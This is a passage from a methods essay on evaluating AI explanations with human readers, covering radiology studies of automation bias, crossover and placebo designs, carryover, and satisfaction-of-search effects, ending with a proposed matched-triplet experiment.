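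Written rationales create a different risk, because good writing can make a wrong diagnosis sound reasonable. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an August 2026 study by Jiyoung Song and others in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, they read the cases first without help and then with suggestions and rationales from one of two language models. One model was right 76% of the time and the other 27%.

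Better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept wrong ones. The odds ratio for accepting a wrong suggestion was 1.71, which would raise the share accepted from 40% to 53%. Expertise made readers less likely to accept wrong suggestions, with an odds ratio of 0.54, which would lower the share from 40% to 26%. In one case, a model mistook a tumour of the lung's lining for a different cancer and gave a well-argued rationale, and four out of five readers accepted the mistake.

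This is good evidence that persuasive writing can mislead readers. The evidence that expertise protects them is weaker, because ten readers may differ in many other ways. The comparison between the two models also partly reflects human help, because the better one worked from radiologists' descriptions and the weaker one from the images themselves.

Even experienced readers often follow wrong advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) studied 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases, either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. When the model's first suggestion and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 80% of the time if they saw a ranked list of five possibilities, and 30% if they saw step-by-step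 reasoning. The model did not make the same mistakes in each format, so differences between the cases may explain part of this gap.

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help. But the model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a plain answer (75%). On cases where the model was right in both formats or wrong in both, Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from the reasoning. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement in diagnoses came from the explanation.

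### Crowdworkers or intended users

Crowdworkers have the advantage of being cheap and plentiful. A researcher can recruit hundreds in a few days, test several versions of an explanation and repeat the experiment if something goes wrong. Specialists are busy, so a study that depends on them may end up with only four or five, all from the same hospital.

Crowdworkers are a good choice when the explanation is meant for the general public, or when the task needs no special knowledge. For example, a doctor would have had no advantage in the experiment on wavy lines in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. Crowdworkers can also show whether people understand what the colours on a map mean.

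Nonexperts are a poor substitute for experts when readers need knowledge of the subject to notice a mistake. A radiologist can compare a rationale with the scan, while most other people can only judge whether the rationale sounds sensible. The experiment by Song and others suggests that such readers would be easier to mislead. Training does not always fix this, and novices may even respond in the opposite way from experts, as they did when hip fractures were rare.

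A larger sample can't solve this problem. If a budget will pay for either 300 crowdworkers or 15 specialists, the crowdworkers will give a much more precise estimate, but only of how crowdworkers perform. For a tool that specialists will use, the 15 specialists are usually the better choice, especially as each can read many cases. Yu and Spitzer showed that larger groups are also possible. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays each. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 4.7 points higher for those who saw explanations than for those who saw only the AI's output. Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain came from fewer false alarms.

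A sensible compromise is to test early versions with crowdworkers, who cost less, and use the intended users for the main result. Researchers can check how well the crowdworkers' results carry over to the intended users by giving both groups the same small set of cases. If the groups rank the explanations differently, researchers should not use the crowdworkers' results to choose which explanation goes into the main study.

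### Recruiting and preparing readers

Before recruiting, researchers should describe the people who will use the explanation, including their job, experience and familiarity with AI. They can then draw readers from several workplaces and report how many they invited and how many refused. In Howard's experiment, members of the research team knew nine of the ten radiologists and found the tenth in the telephone directory. The survey of 108 radiologists had a stronger design because the researchers first chose mammography centres at random from across the country. A study of explanations in a company could similarly invite a random sample of the staff who check the model's outputs, instead of asking for enthusiasts.

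Readers also need to know how to use the explanation. In *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, radiology residents used a language model to interpret brain scans before and after a ten-minute tutorial. They did significantly better with the model than with an ordinary internet search, but only after the tutorial. Researchers who don't train their readers could therefore reject a useful explanation because the readers don't know how to use it.

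Training cases must be separate from the test cases, so that readers don't learn the answers. The training cases should include some wrong outputs and some unhelpful explanations, since readers who practise only on good examples may learn to trust everything. Readers need the same amount of practice in every condition, including reading without an explanation. Researchers can also vary the training separately to measure its effect, as *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* did by comparing two kinds of tutorial.

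A qualification check before the study begins shows whether a reader can do the basic task. Asking readers to rate their own skill is not enough. UChicago Medicine's *Ability to read mammograms varies widely* reports only a weak correlation between general radiologists' test results and how they rated their own expertise. Some who called themselves advanced scored lower than some who called themselves novices.

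A short test is also imprecise. If readers must get eight out of ten cases right, someone with a true accuracy of 70% will pass about 38% of the time, and someone with a true accuracy of 90% will fail about 7% of the time. A strict pass mark narrows the population studied, so the results may not apply to ordinary users who would have failed. For specialists, it is often better to set a low pass mark that excludes only people who have misunderstood the task, and to use the scores to describe the group.

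Researchers should exclude people before the main task wherever possible. In the experiment with 220 physicians, the researchers began with 274 and removed 54 for failing attention checks, some of which came in the final questionnaire. If one explanation is so tedious that readers stop paying attention, removing those readers afterwards will make that explanation look better than it is. It is safer to analyse everyone who started the main task and report separately whether the result changes without those who failed a later check.

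## Comparison conditions, reading order and memory

Because readers differ so much, the fairest way to test an explanation is to have the same person judge the same case with and without it. But the first judgement can affect the second. Radiologists limit this problem by doing both readings in one sitting or several weeks apart, and each arrangement introduces its own biases.

### Both readings in one sitting

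In sequential reading, the reader judges a case without help and records an answer. The aid then appears, and the reader can change the answer. Researchers score both answers and attribute the difference to the aid. The FDA suggests this design for software that doctors should consult only after reading the scan themselves. The two answers come minutes apart, so the reader's alertness and caution hardly change between them, which makes the comparison precise.

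One bias comes from the extra time spent on each case. Suppose a reader gets 70 of 100 cases right at first and would get 74 right after looking at each case again without explanations. If the reader gets 78 right after seeing the explanations, their measured benefit will be eight more correct answers, although they added only four.

Readers who know that help is coming may also put less effort into the first answer, or hold back a doubtful finding until they have seen the aid. The FDA suggests withholding the aid for a random selection of cases and telling the reader only after they have recorded the first answer. Any first answer might then be the final one, so the reader has a reason to take it seriously. The selection differs between readers, so for every case, some readers still see the aid.

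In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) used a three-step version. Ten UK radiologists looked at scans of lung cancer patients and recorded each cancer's stage, or how far it had spread. They then saw the stage recommended by a simulated AI and could revise their answer. Finally, they saw an explanation and could revise it again. Separating the last two steps shows what the explanation added to the recommendation.

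Each radiologist judged three patients, and only one stage changed after an explanation across these roughly 30 readings. Yet the radiologists said the explanations made them more likely to adopt the AI. On a scale where 3 meant no more likely than without explanations and 5 was the maximum, the median ratings were 5 for heatmaps, 4.5 for feature plots and 4 for decision trees.

The lack of revisions is only weak evidence that the explanations were useless, because the researchers had altered just one recommendation per radiologist, which left few mistakes to correct. The participants' enthusiasm is also weak evidence that the explanations were useful, because all ten participants co-authored the paper. A radiologist had also prepared the explanations from real clinical reports, so they were probably better than a model's own. The test of usefulness compared ratings with 1, the lowest possible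 score, so no rating could count against the explanations.

Baskerville and colleagues always presented the simplest of the three kinds of explanation first, so that details from a fuller one would not influence how radiologists judged a simpler one. This was sensible, but this order means that practice may have affected the comparison between the three kinds.

### Readings in separate sessions

In a crossover study, researchers randomly divide the cases into two groups, and each reader judges all of them twice:

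| | Session 1 | Session 2, at least four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Case group A | Without the aid | With the aid |
| Case group B | With the aid | Without the aid |

The gap between sessions, called the washout, gives readers time to forget the cases. The FDA recommends at least four weeks and asks researchers to justify a shorter gap with data. If practice makes everyone 3 points more accurate in session 2, the gain raises the average for each condition by 1.5 points and cancels out of the comparison. The FDA considers this design particularly suitable for aids that are available throughout the reading, as many explanations are. Its main drawback is that a reader's performance varies from one month to the next, which adds noise.

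Some studies include a washout but use the same order for everyone. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, had radiologists read mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. Any effect of practice would therefore look like an effect of the AI.

Repeating the unaided reading can show how large such effects are. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, four radiologists classified 200 mammogram images twice without help, six weeks apart, before the next stage of the experiment.

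Four weeks may be too short for some explanation studies. A radiologist sees many similar scans in a month, but a reader who catches an AI inventing a figure about a company's pension plan may remember that case for much longer. Researchers can check this in a pilot by mixing old and new cases after the planned gap and asking readers which ones they have seen before.

Researchers can also have each reader judge each case only once, rotating the conditions so that every case appears under every condition for some readers. The FDA suggests planning such rotations with a Latin square, a grid in which each condition appears once in every row and column. With this design, readers can't remember a case from an earlier reading, but the study needs more readers or cases for the same precision.

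### What to compare the explanation with

Comparing readers who have an AI's output and its explanation with readers who have neither measures the combined effect of the output and the explanation. In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system*, nine radiologists first judged breast ultrasound images without the model's help, then saw its estimated cancer risk together with its explanation. Any improvement might have come entirely from the risk estimate. Gaube and colleagues avoided this problem by giving physicians the same written advice with and without marks on the X-ray.

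A study therefore needs a condition in which readers see the output alone. It also needs a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. These invented results show why:

| What the reader sees | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| The case only | 70% |
| The case and the model's output | 76% |
| The case, the output and a placebo explanation | 78% |
| The case, the output and the real explanation | 79% |

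A study that compared only the conditions in the top and bottom rows would report a gain of 9 points. The output accounts for 6 of these points, the mere presence of an explanation for 2, and the information in the explanation for 1.

For software that gives a second opinion, the FDA also mentions a possible control in which two doctors read each scan. The equivalent for an explanation would be a second person who checks the output. This comparison is demanding but useful for an organisation deciding how to spend its money.

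Readers should also have equal time under every condition, since people may do better with an explanation just because they spend longer on the case. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4's plain answers averaged 63 words and its step-by-step explanations averaged 189. Adjusting for decision time and text length reduced the advantage of step-by-step explanations from 12.2 points to 4.6 over no help, and from 7.2 points to 2.5 over plain answers.

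Adjusting for reading time makes results hard to interpret, because if an explanation helps by making people think for longer, the adjustment removes part of a real benefit. Controlling time in the experiment itself is better. For example, readers could get two minutes per case under every condition, with those who have no explanation asked to use any spare time to recheck the case. The result would show whether reading the explanation is a better use of the time than taking another look. A smaller group could work at their own pace to show how much time the explanation adds in practice.

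### Placebo explanations

*Beyond Satisfaction* summarises several earlier experiments in which people received placebo explanations. In one, a system recommended healthy choices, and placebo explanations changed people's trust in it as much as real ones did. In another, people agreed with an AI classifier much more often with a placebo than with no explanation. In a third, however, placebos increased trust only when people thought a human had provided them.

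Trust therefore can't show whether an explanation has useful content. Comparing people's accuracy when they see real explanations to their accuracy when they see placebos can show this, as it did in the experiment that *Beyond Satisfaction* reports.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) made its placebos by swapping explanations between cases. A model forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and language models turned its feature attributions into short written explanations. Judgements of the forecasts were 45.0% accurate with no explanation, 47.9% with the right explanation and 45.8% with an explanation of a different forecast. Both kinds of explanation raised confidence, so the increase came from having something to read rather than from its content.

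The judges in this experiment were language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the explanations. The result is therefore not evidence of how people behave, but the same design would work with human readers.

Swapping keeps the length, tone and format realistic. But readers may notice details that don't fit the case and start to distrust the output, so the placebo would do harm instead of having no effect. A longer restatement of the output may be a safer placebo for a written explanation. For image models, researchers can use a saliency map that is unrelated to the model, much as Colin and colleagues included an uninformative map as a control. Researchers should check in a pilot that readers find the placebo as believable as the real explanation.

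### Readers can't unlearn a model

A washout is meant to make readers forget the cases, but they may still remember how the model works, which is what people learn from a good explanation. Someone who learns from saliency maps that a model uses snow to recognise wolves will probably still know it a month later. If that person then judges the model without maps, the result will not show how people perform when they have never seen an explanation.

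This carryover makes explanations look less useful than they are. Suppose people are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, and keep half of this gain after the explanations are gone. Half of the readers start without explanations and half start with them:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reader group 1 | 70% without explanations | 80% with explanations |
| Reader group 2 | 80% with explanations | 75% without explanations |

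The averages are 80% with explanations and 72.5% without, so the measured benefit is 7.5 points instead of 10. Session 1 alone gives the correct 10 points, but less precisely, because it compares different people. The problem is worse in the usual radiology version, which divides the cases instead of the readers. Every reader sees some explanations in session 1, so even the unaided readings in that session may benefit from them.

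One solution is to start every reader with the model's output alone. In session 2, researchers randomly assign each reader to the output alone, a placebo or the real explanation. Nobody has seen an explanation before the initial readings, which also show how skilled and cautious each reader is. The group that continues with the output alone shows how much people improve through practice. If that group improves from 70% to 73% and the group with real explanations improves from 70% to 81%, the explanations account for 8 points. Each reader tests at most one kind of explanation, so the study needs more readers.

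Another solution is to use a different model for each condition, each with its own planted fault. Knowing that one model relies on snow doesn't help a reader discover that another relies on a hospital's tag. Researchers should vary which model goes with which condition, because some faults are easier to find than others. Some learning will still carry over, since readers get better at interpreting the maps, and those who have found one fault may start looking for more.

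Because of carryover, researchers who test explanations of the same model again should recruit new readers, even if all the cases are new.

If an explanation is meant to teach people about a model, what they retain is part of the benefit. Hase and Bansal measured this by having people predict the model's output once they could no longer see the explanations. A delayed session without explanations could show how long the knowledge lasts.

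### How order affects automation bias

Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong. Explanations might reduce it by exposing the machine's mistakes or increase it by making those mistakes more convincing. The order of the cases affects this bias because people's trust depends on how the machine has performed so far.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately put ten correct suggestions first to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Among the least experienced radiologists, 79.7% of ratings were correct when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The gap between the two figures for each group combines the benefit of good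 advice with the harm of bad advice.

If several wrong outputs happen to come at the start, readers may distrust the model for the rest of the session. Researchers should therefore randomise the order of cases separately for each reader. If they want to build trust first, as Dratsch's team did, they should do it the same way in every condition.

A fixed order of conditions is less of a problem when it would likely bias the study against the result it found. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), readers of screening mammograms worked without AI in one round and with it in the next. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these cases less often and more briefly. Practice would normally have improved their performance in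 the second round, so it can't easily explain such a large fall.

Researchers also need to score what readers decide to do, because scoring only the category they assign to a finding can miss errors in management. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found that trainees sometimes put a breast finding in the right category but still changed the patient's management to follow wrong advice.

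### Do heatmaps help radiologists reject wrong advice?

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, *European Radiology*, 2026) tested whether an explanation reduces automation bias. Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms under three conditions: without help, then with an AI's rating of how suspicious each mammogram looked, and with both the rating and a Grad-CAM heatmap. Half of the cases were cancers. The sessions were at least a month apart.

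The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings up or down by one category, enough to be wrong but still plausible. The radiologists sometimes saw the rating before making their own decision and sometimes only afterwards, when they could revise it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives these results for the altered ratings:

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
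| Rating shown first: radiologist followed it | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Rating shown second: radiologist changed a correct answer towards it | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

When radiologists saw the rating first, the least experienced followed wrong advice 41.7% of the time without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. The most experienced did so 30.0% of the time without heatmaps and in about one case in six with them. On mammograms with unaltered ratings, accuracy was 86.2% without help and 90.1% with ratings and heatmaps, but that comparison can't separate the benefit of the heatmaps from that of the ratings.

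The order of the sessions may explain part of the result. AuntMinnieEurope calls the three conditions "sequential", lists the heatmaps last and mentions no randomisation. If the heatmaps did come last for everyone, the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time. They had also already spent a session with a tool whose advice was wrong on 60 of 200 cases, and may have learned to trust it less. A month's gap might erase the memory of a particular mammogram, but probably not the impression that the tool is unreliable. Remembering the cases or distrusting the tool would reduce how often they followed wrong advice, even if the heatmaps had no effect.

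It is unclear from AuntMinnieEurope's account whether the researchers altered the same ratings in both AI sessions. If they did, some radiologists may have recognised a mistake they had already considered. If not, the mistakes may have been easier to spot in one session than in the other.

The heatmaps may also have helped readers spot the altered ratings. If the researchers changed a rating but not its heatmap, the heatmap still explained the original rating and may have visibly conflicted with the new one. When a real model makes a mistake, the heatmap explains the mistaken output and may support it, so real errors could be harder to catch.

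Some of the 65 decisions may not have been automation bias, since radiologists often differ by one category even without advice. The unaided session could help correct for this by showing how often the same radiologists chose the altered category on their own.

The size of the effect is also unclear. When the rating came first, participants followed wrong advice in 32 of 180 decisions with heatmaps and 65 of 180 without them, an odds ratio of 0.38. If all 360 decisions were independent, the standard error on the log scale would be about 0.25 and the 95% confidence interval would be 0.23 to 0.62. The researchers' adjusted model gives a weaker effect, an odds ratio of 0.56, but a narrower interval of 0.44 to 0.71. That interval implies a standard error of about 0.12, which would be expected from about four times as many independent decisions.

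The decisions were not independent, because the same six people judged the same mammograms. Comparing people with themselves can make an estimate more precise, but allowing for differences between readers and cases normally moves an odds ratio further from 1. The model may have included decisions besides these 360, but AuntMinnieEurope does not specify the model's data, so the discrepancy remains unexplained. Both estimates favour the heatmaps, but neither removes the effect of the fixed reading order.

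In a separate commentary, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns that saliency maps show which parts of an image influenced a model's output but not why, and that they can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He also advises doctors to form their own opinion before looking at the AI's. His experiment offers little support for that advice, since radiologists followed wrong ratings about equally often whether they saw them first or second, although the two measures are not quite the same. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis and late ones made little difference. An explanation study should therefore show the output when its users would normally see it.

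Spitzer's own experiment avoided carryover between conditions by giving each radiologist only one kind of output, and it found no similar benefit from explanations. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed plain answers about as often as step-by-step reasoning. The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors decide when to reject the model's advice, but this depends on the comparison with ranked lists of diagnoses. The plain-answer comparison is rough because the model was wrong on only five of the 20 cases in that format and four with step-by-step reasoning.

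Heatmaps may be better than written reasoning at exposing mistakes, because a radiologist can quickly see that a highlighted area looks healthy. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to show this. A more convincing test would repeat Pesapane's experiment with new radiologists, randomly assigning half of them to see the heatmaps before the session with ratings alone. It would use the model's natural mistakes and add a condition with placebo heatmaps.

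## Satisfaction of search: what is missed after a first finding

A radiologist who finds a tumour on a chest X-ray may overlook a broken rib that they would have noticed if the tumour hadn't been there. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search. Psychologists see the same thing in simple laboratory tasks and call it a subsequent search miss. If it also happens when people check explanations, a person who spots one fault will be less likely to spot the next, and a study with only one fault per case can't reveal the effect.

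*From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) credits Tuddenham and Smith with first describing these errors in the 1960s. They thought that a radiologist who had found something that made sense of the image felt satisfied and stopped looking. Nobody tested this idea for nearly 30 years.

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, measured the effect by adding a simulated nodule, a small round spot, to X-rays that already showed another abnormality. Readers detected the original abnormalities less accurately when the nodule was present. This was strong evidence for the effect, because the original abnormalities were the same with and without the nodule. The study did not establish why readers missed them.

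### Three accounts of the missed finding

The oldest explanation is that people stop searching too early. Berbaum's team tested this in *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (1991) by timing ten observers, who spent about as long on X-rays with an added nodule as on those without one. The team's *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998) tracked the gaze of 20 radiologists. They looked for 9.4 seconds at original abnormalities that they missed when a nodule was present, and for 9.5 seconds at abnormalities that they detected when there was no nodule. Many of the misses therefore happened after the radiologist had looked straight at the abnormality.

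A second explanation is that the first finding changes what people look for. For example, someone who has just found a nodule searches for more nodules and overlooks a fracture. Adamo's review describes simulated baggage searches with close to 100 kinds of target. People missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first, and fewest when the two were identical. But they still missed some identical ones, so this can't be the only cause.

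Looking for one thing can make people miss others. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small white nodules. The researchers had put a picture of a gorilla in one set of scans, and 20 of the radiologists didn't report it.

The third account is that a first finding uses up attention or memory. In one experiment in Adamo's review, people missed fewer second targets if the first one disappeared from the screen once they had found it. In another, surrounding clutter made a target harder to find only when people had already found a different one.

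Adamo and colleagues combine these ideas in their attentional template theory. They propose that after people find a target, they keep an image of it in mind, which takes up memory and draws their attention to similar things until it fades. Early stopping has only a small role in the theory, and by then many researchers shared that view. Wolfe had written that Berbaum's work showed the early stopping explanation to be incorrect, though he accepted that stopping early seemed to contribute to some errors.

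### Ghosts in the forest

Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) object in *Satisfaction of search* that total reading time is a poor measure of searching, because it includes time spent examining and reporting the first finding. They cite a 2013 experiment with chest CT scans, in which readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the other slices, so total time hardly changed even though they searched the rest of the scan less.

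To measure searching directly, the researchers hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of dense forest. Each of 36 scenes had an obvious face, placed where it stood out from the background, and a faint one, placed where it blended in. The researchers made two more versions of each scene by removing one face or the other. In each matched triplet, the faint face has the same position and background whether or not the obvious face is there, so any difference in how often people find it must come from the obvious face.

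Sixty people with no training in radiology looked for the "ghosts". They formed three groups of 20, and each group saw a different version of each scene, so nobody saw a scene twice. Another 24 scenes had one obvious face or none. Participants knew a scene could have up to two faces. They clicked on each face they found, rated their confidence, said whether the face was happy or angry, and kept searching until they chose to stop. They had 30 minutes for all 60 scenes.

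The researchers also gave a shorter version to 18 radiologists at a conference in Vienna.

| | Lay participants | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious face found when alone | 95.0% | 96.3% |
| Obvious face found beside a faint one | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Faint face found when alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Faint face found beside an obvious one | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Time before finishing, faint face alone and missed | 16.5 s | 31.9 s |
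| Time before finishing, obvious face found and faint one missed | 12.8 s | 21.2 s |

Both groups found fewer faint faces when an obvious one was present, and both stopped searching sooner after finding the obvious one. The times for lay participants exclude the time they spent reporting faces. A programming error prevented the researchers from subtracting this time for the radiologists, so the radiologists' search time probably fell by more than the table shows. The radiologists' results are also less precise, because there were fewer of them than the 40 people the researchers had estimated they needed, and each saw only half as many scenes.

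Lay participants differed in how long they kept searching after finding an obvious face, from 2.4 to 21.2 seconds. Those who searched longer found more of the faint faces in two-face scenes (a correlation of 0.54), as expected, since longer searches find more in any scene. They also missed fewer faint faces because of the obvious one, which is more telling, but this correlation was weaker (−0.32).

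Stopping early may have been partly reasonable, because a faint face was less likely in a scene that had an obvious one. Each lay participant saw 36 scenes with an obvious face, of which 12 (a third) also had a faint one. Of the 24 scenes without an obvious face, 12 (half) had a faint one. Nobody told participants these proportions, but they could have formed a rough idea of them during practice. Wolfe compares searchers to berry pickers, who do best to move to the next bush when the current one yields less than average.

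The experiment is good evidence that people miss things partly because they stop searching early after a first finding, at least when images are cluttered and time is short. It can't show how much of the 10-point loss comes from this. Hollingworth and colleagues did not test the other two accounts, which could explain the rest.

### Why the usual comparison is biased

The fall from 58.3% to 48.1% is calculated from every scene with a faint face. Many psychologists instead use a conditional comparison, which, of the two-target scenes, counts only those in which the person found the obvious target first. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, show that this comparison can produce an effect where none exists, even though it seems closer to the question of what happens after a first finding.

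Suppose people find 90% of obvious targets and 65% of faint ones, and finding one has no influence on finding the other. When they find both, they find the obvious one first 80% of the time. In 1,000 scenes with both targets, the results would be:

| Outcome | Scenes |
|---|---|
| Both found, obvious one first | 468 |
| Both found, faint one first | 117 |
| Only the obvious one found | 315 |
| Only the faint one found | 65 |
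| Neither found | 35 |

People find the faint target in 468 + 117 + 65 = 650 scenes, or 65%, the same rate as when it is alone. The conditional comparison keeps only the 468 and the 315, and 468 out of 783 is about 60%. The apparent loss of 5 points arises because the comparison drops the scenes in which the faint target happened to be easy to find, while the figure for faint targets on their own still includes such scenes.

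Becker and colleagues correct for this by calculating what the conditional figure would be if there were no effect. Let *p* be the share of faint targets that people find when these are alone. Let *s* be the share of double finds in which the obvious target came first. The expected figure is then

*p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + 1 − *p*).

For Hollingworth's lay participants, *p* is 0.583. They found both faces in 46.7% of the two-face scenes, with the obvious one first in 41.1% and the faint one first in 5.6%, so *s* is 41.1 / 46.7, or 0.88. Since *ps* is 0.513, the expected figure is 0.513 / (0.513 + 0.417), or 55.2%. They found only the obvious face in 48.3% of the scenes, so the observed figure is 41.1 / (41.1 + 48.3), or 46.0%.

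Hollingworth and colleagues made this calculation for each participant and averaged the results, getting an expected figure of 55.4% and an observed figure of 46.2%. The uncorrected comparison would have shown a loss of about 12 points, from 58.3% to 46.2%, of which about 3 are bias and 9 are a real effect. For the radiologists, the expected figure was 66.3% and the observed figure was 47.4%.

The bias was small here because people nearly always found the obvious face first, but it grows when the order varies more. Becker and colleagues reanalysed two of their own experiments, in which 59 students searched for letters that were similarly hard to find. The conditional comparison had shown a significant effect in both, and the correction removed it completely. In data from a 2019 experiment by Stephen Adamo and others, the correction roughly halved the effect but left it significant.

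Nobody knows how many older results would still hold, because most papers don't report the order in which people found the targets. Some radiology experiments counted every case and still found an effect. But Becker and colleagues point to one of Berbaum's experiments where the effect was significant only after the researchers dropped the 15% of cases in which readers hadn't reported the added abnormality.

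### Results that don't fit

*Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (Adamo, Roque and colleagues, 2023) tested the template theory on computer-generated breast images. Each image contained up to two lesions, either masses or specks of calcium. Thirty-four people with experience of breast imaging and 42 students found 52.2% of single lesions and 29.6% of second lesions. The drop was almost the same for both groups.

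The students found 36.7% of second lesions that were like the first and 18.9% of those that were different, as the theory predicts. The experienced readers found about 30% of each kind. They found similar lesions more quickly, so the first lesion may still have guided their search, but it didn't affect which lesions they missed.

The loss of 22.6 points is probably an overestimate. To remove the bias in the conditional comparison, the researchers compared each second lesion with the same lesion alone in a matching image. Becker and colleagues had found that this method removed only 8% of the apparent effect in the 2019 data, while their own method removed about half. Matching the images doesn't control for everything that makes a target easy to find on a particular occasion, such as how alert the reader is. Each person also saw all three versions of every image and may have remembered some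 of them. The experienced readers found no more lesions than the students, so the images may not have required their skill.

*Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) reports a result that is harder to reconcile. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. The nodule made them more reluctant to report anything else, but it didn't change their accuracy, measured with ROC analysis, or their reading time. At the midpoint of their confidence thresholds, adding the nodule reduced the share of other abnormalities they reported from 35% to 29%, and their false alarms from 11.5% to 7.5%.

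A study that counted only hits would have called this satisfaction of search. When Berbaum's team reanalysed their early experiments, they found both the same reluctance and a loss of accuracy. They don't know why the loss of accuracy had disappeared by 2015. Hollingworth's participants may also have become more cautious after a first find, but they raised too few false alarms to tell.

Remedies have had little success. *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* (2016) notes that an earlier study found no benefit from a checklist, although readers in that study had to turn away from the image to use it.

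### When the computer misses something

People also miss things when a computer fails to mark them, which is easy to confuse with satisfaction of search. In *Automation bias in action*, ten readers examined mammograms from 60 cases, and the AI missed the cancer in 14 of them. Median sensitivity for those 14 cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so a typical reader found five or six of them instead of about ten.

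The changes in gaze were much smaller. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, which is about one fewer in 30 seconds. On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, they looked at each spot for slightly less time with AI (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). AuntMinnie reports this second result for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract does not. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as finding no change in gaze when the AI's marks were correct.

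The researchers interpret these results as reduced search effort, but such a small change in gaze can hardly explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Some of the loss may come from greater caution about recalling women. Specificity rose from 21% to 39% on the healthy cases with false marks, so readers recalled fewer of these women even though the marks favored recall. Looking at less of the breast isn't always harmful. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a study by Jessie Gommers and others in which radiologists with AI looked at 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, while their AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97.

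In satisfaction of search, a reader misses one finding because they have already found another. In the mammogram study, a reader could miss the cancer without having found anything, because the absence of a mark from the software suggested that there was nothing to find. Better software would reduce misses of this kind, but satisfaction of search can occur even when no software is involved.

The two can occur together. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum and Caldwell gave readers computer marks that pointed to the added nodules. Even marks that were always right did not reduce satisfaction of search for the other abnormalities. Readers also seemed stricter about what they reported than in the earlier experiments, and Berbaum and Caldwell think this may be because readers searched less.

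### Matched triplets for explanations

All of these experiments used images, so it is only a hypothesis that people judging explanations behave the same way. Missing a fault after finding the first matters most when the reader needs to find every fault. Someone who only has to accept or reject an output can reasonably stop at the first serious one. But an engineer who finds and fixes a model's reliance on a hospital's tag may then release the model with a second fault still in place.

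A study could use a model that assesses travel insurance claims and writes a rationale for each decision. Readers are given the claim and the policy, and mark every error in the rationale. For each of 36 claims, the researchers write an obvious error (fault A) and a subtle one (fault B). For a claim about a cancelled flight, the rationale might cite a clause about pets (fault A) and give the hotel bill as £640 instead of £460 (fault B). Each rationale has three versions, one with only fault A, one with only fault B, and one with both. In the versions with one fault, a correct sentence of the same length replaces the other fault.

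Neither fault should reveal the other or change whether the claim is valid. A pilot should confirm that readers find nearly all of the obvious faults and about half of the subtle ones. If they find almost every subtle fault, the study is unlikely to show much loss in detection.

Each reader sees each claim once, in one of the three versions:

| | Claims 1–12 | Claims 13–24 | Claims 25–36 |
|---|---|---|---|
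| Reader group 1 | Fault A | Fault B | Both |
| Reader group 2 | Fault B | Both | Fault A |
| Reader group 3 | Both | Fault A | Fault B |

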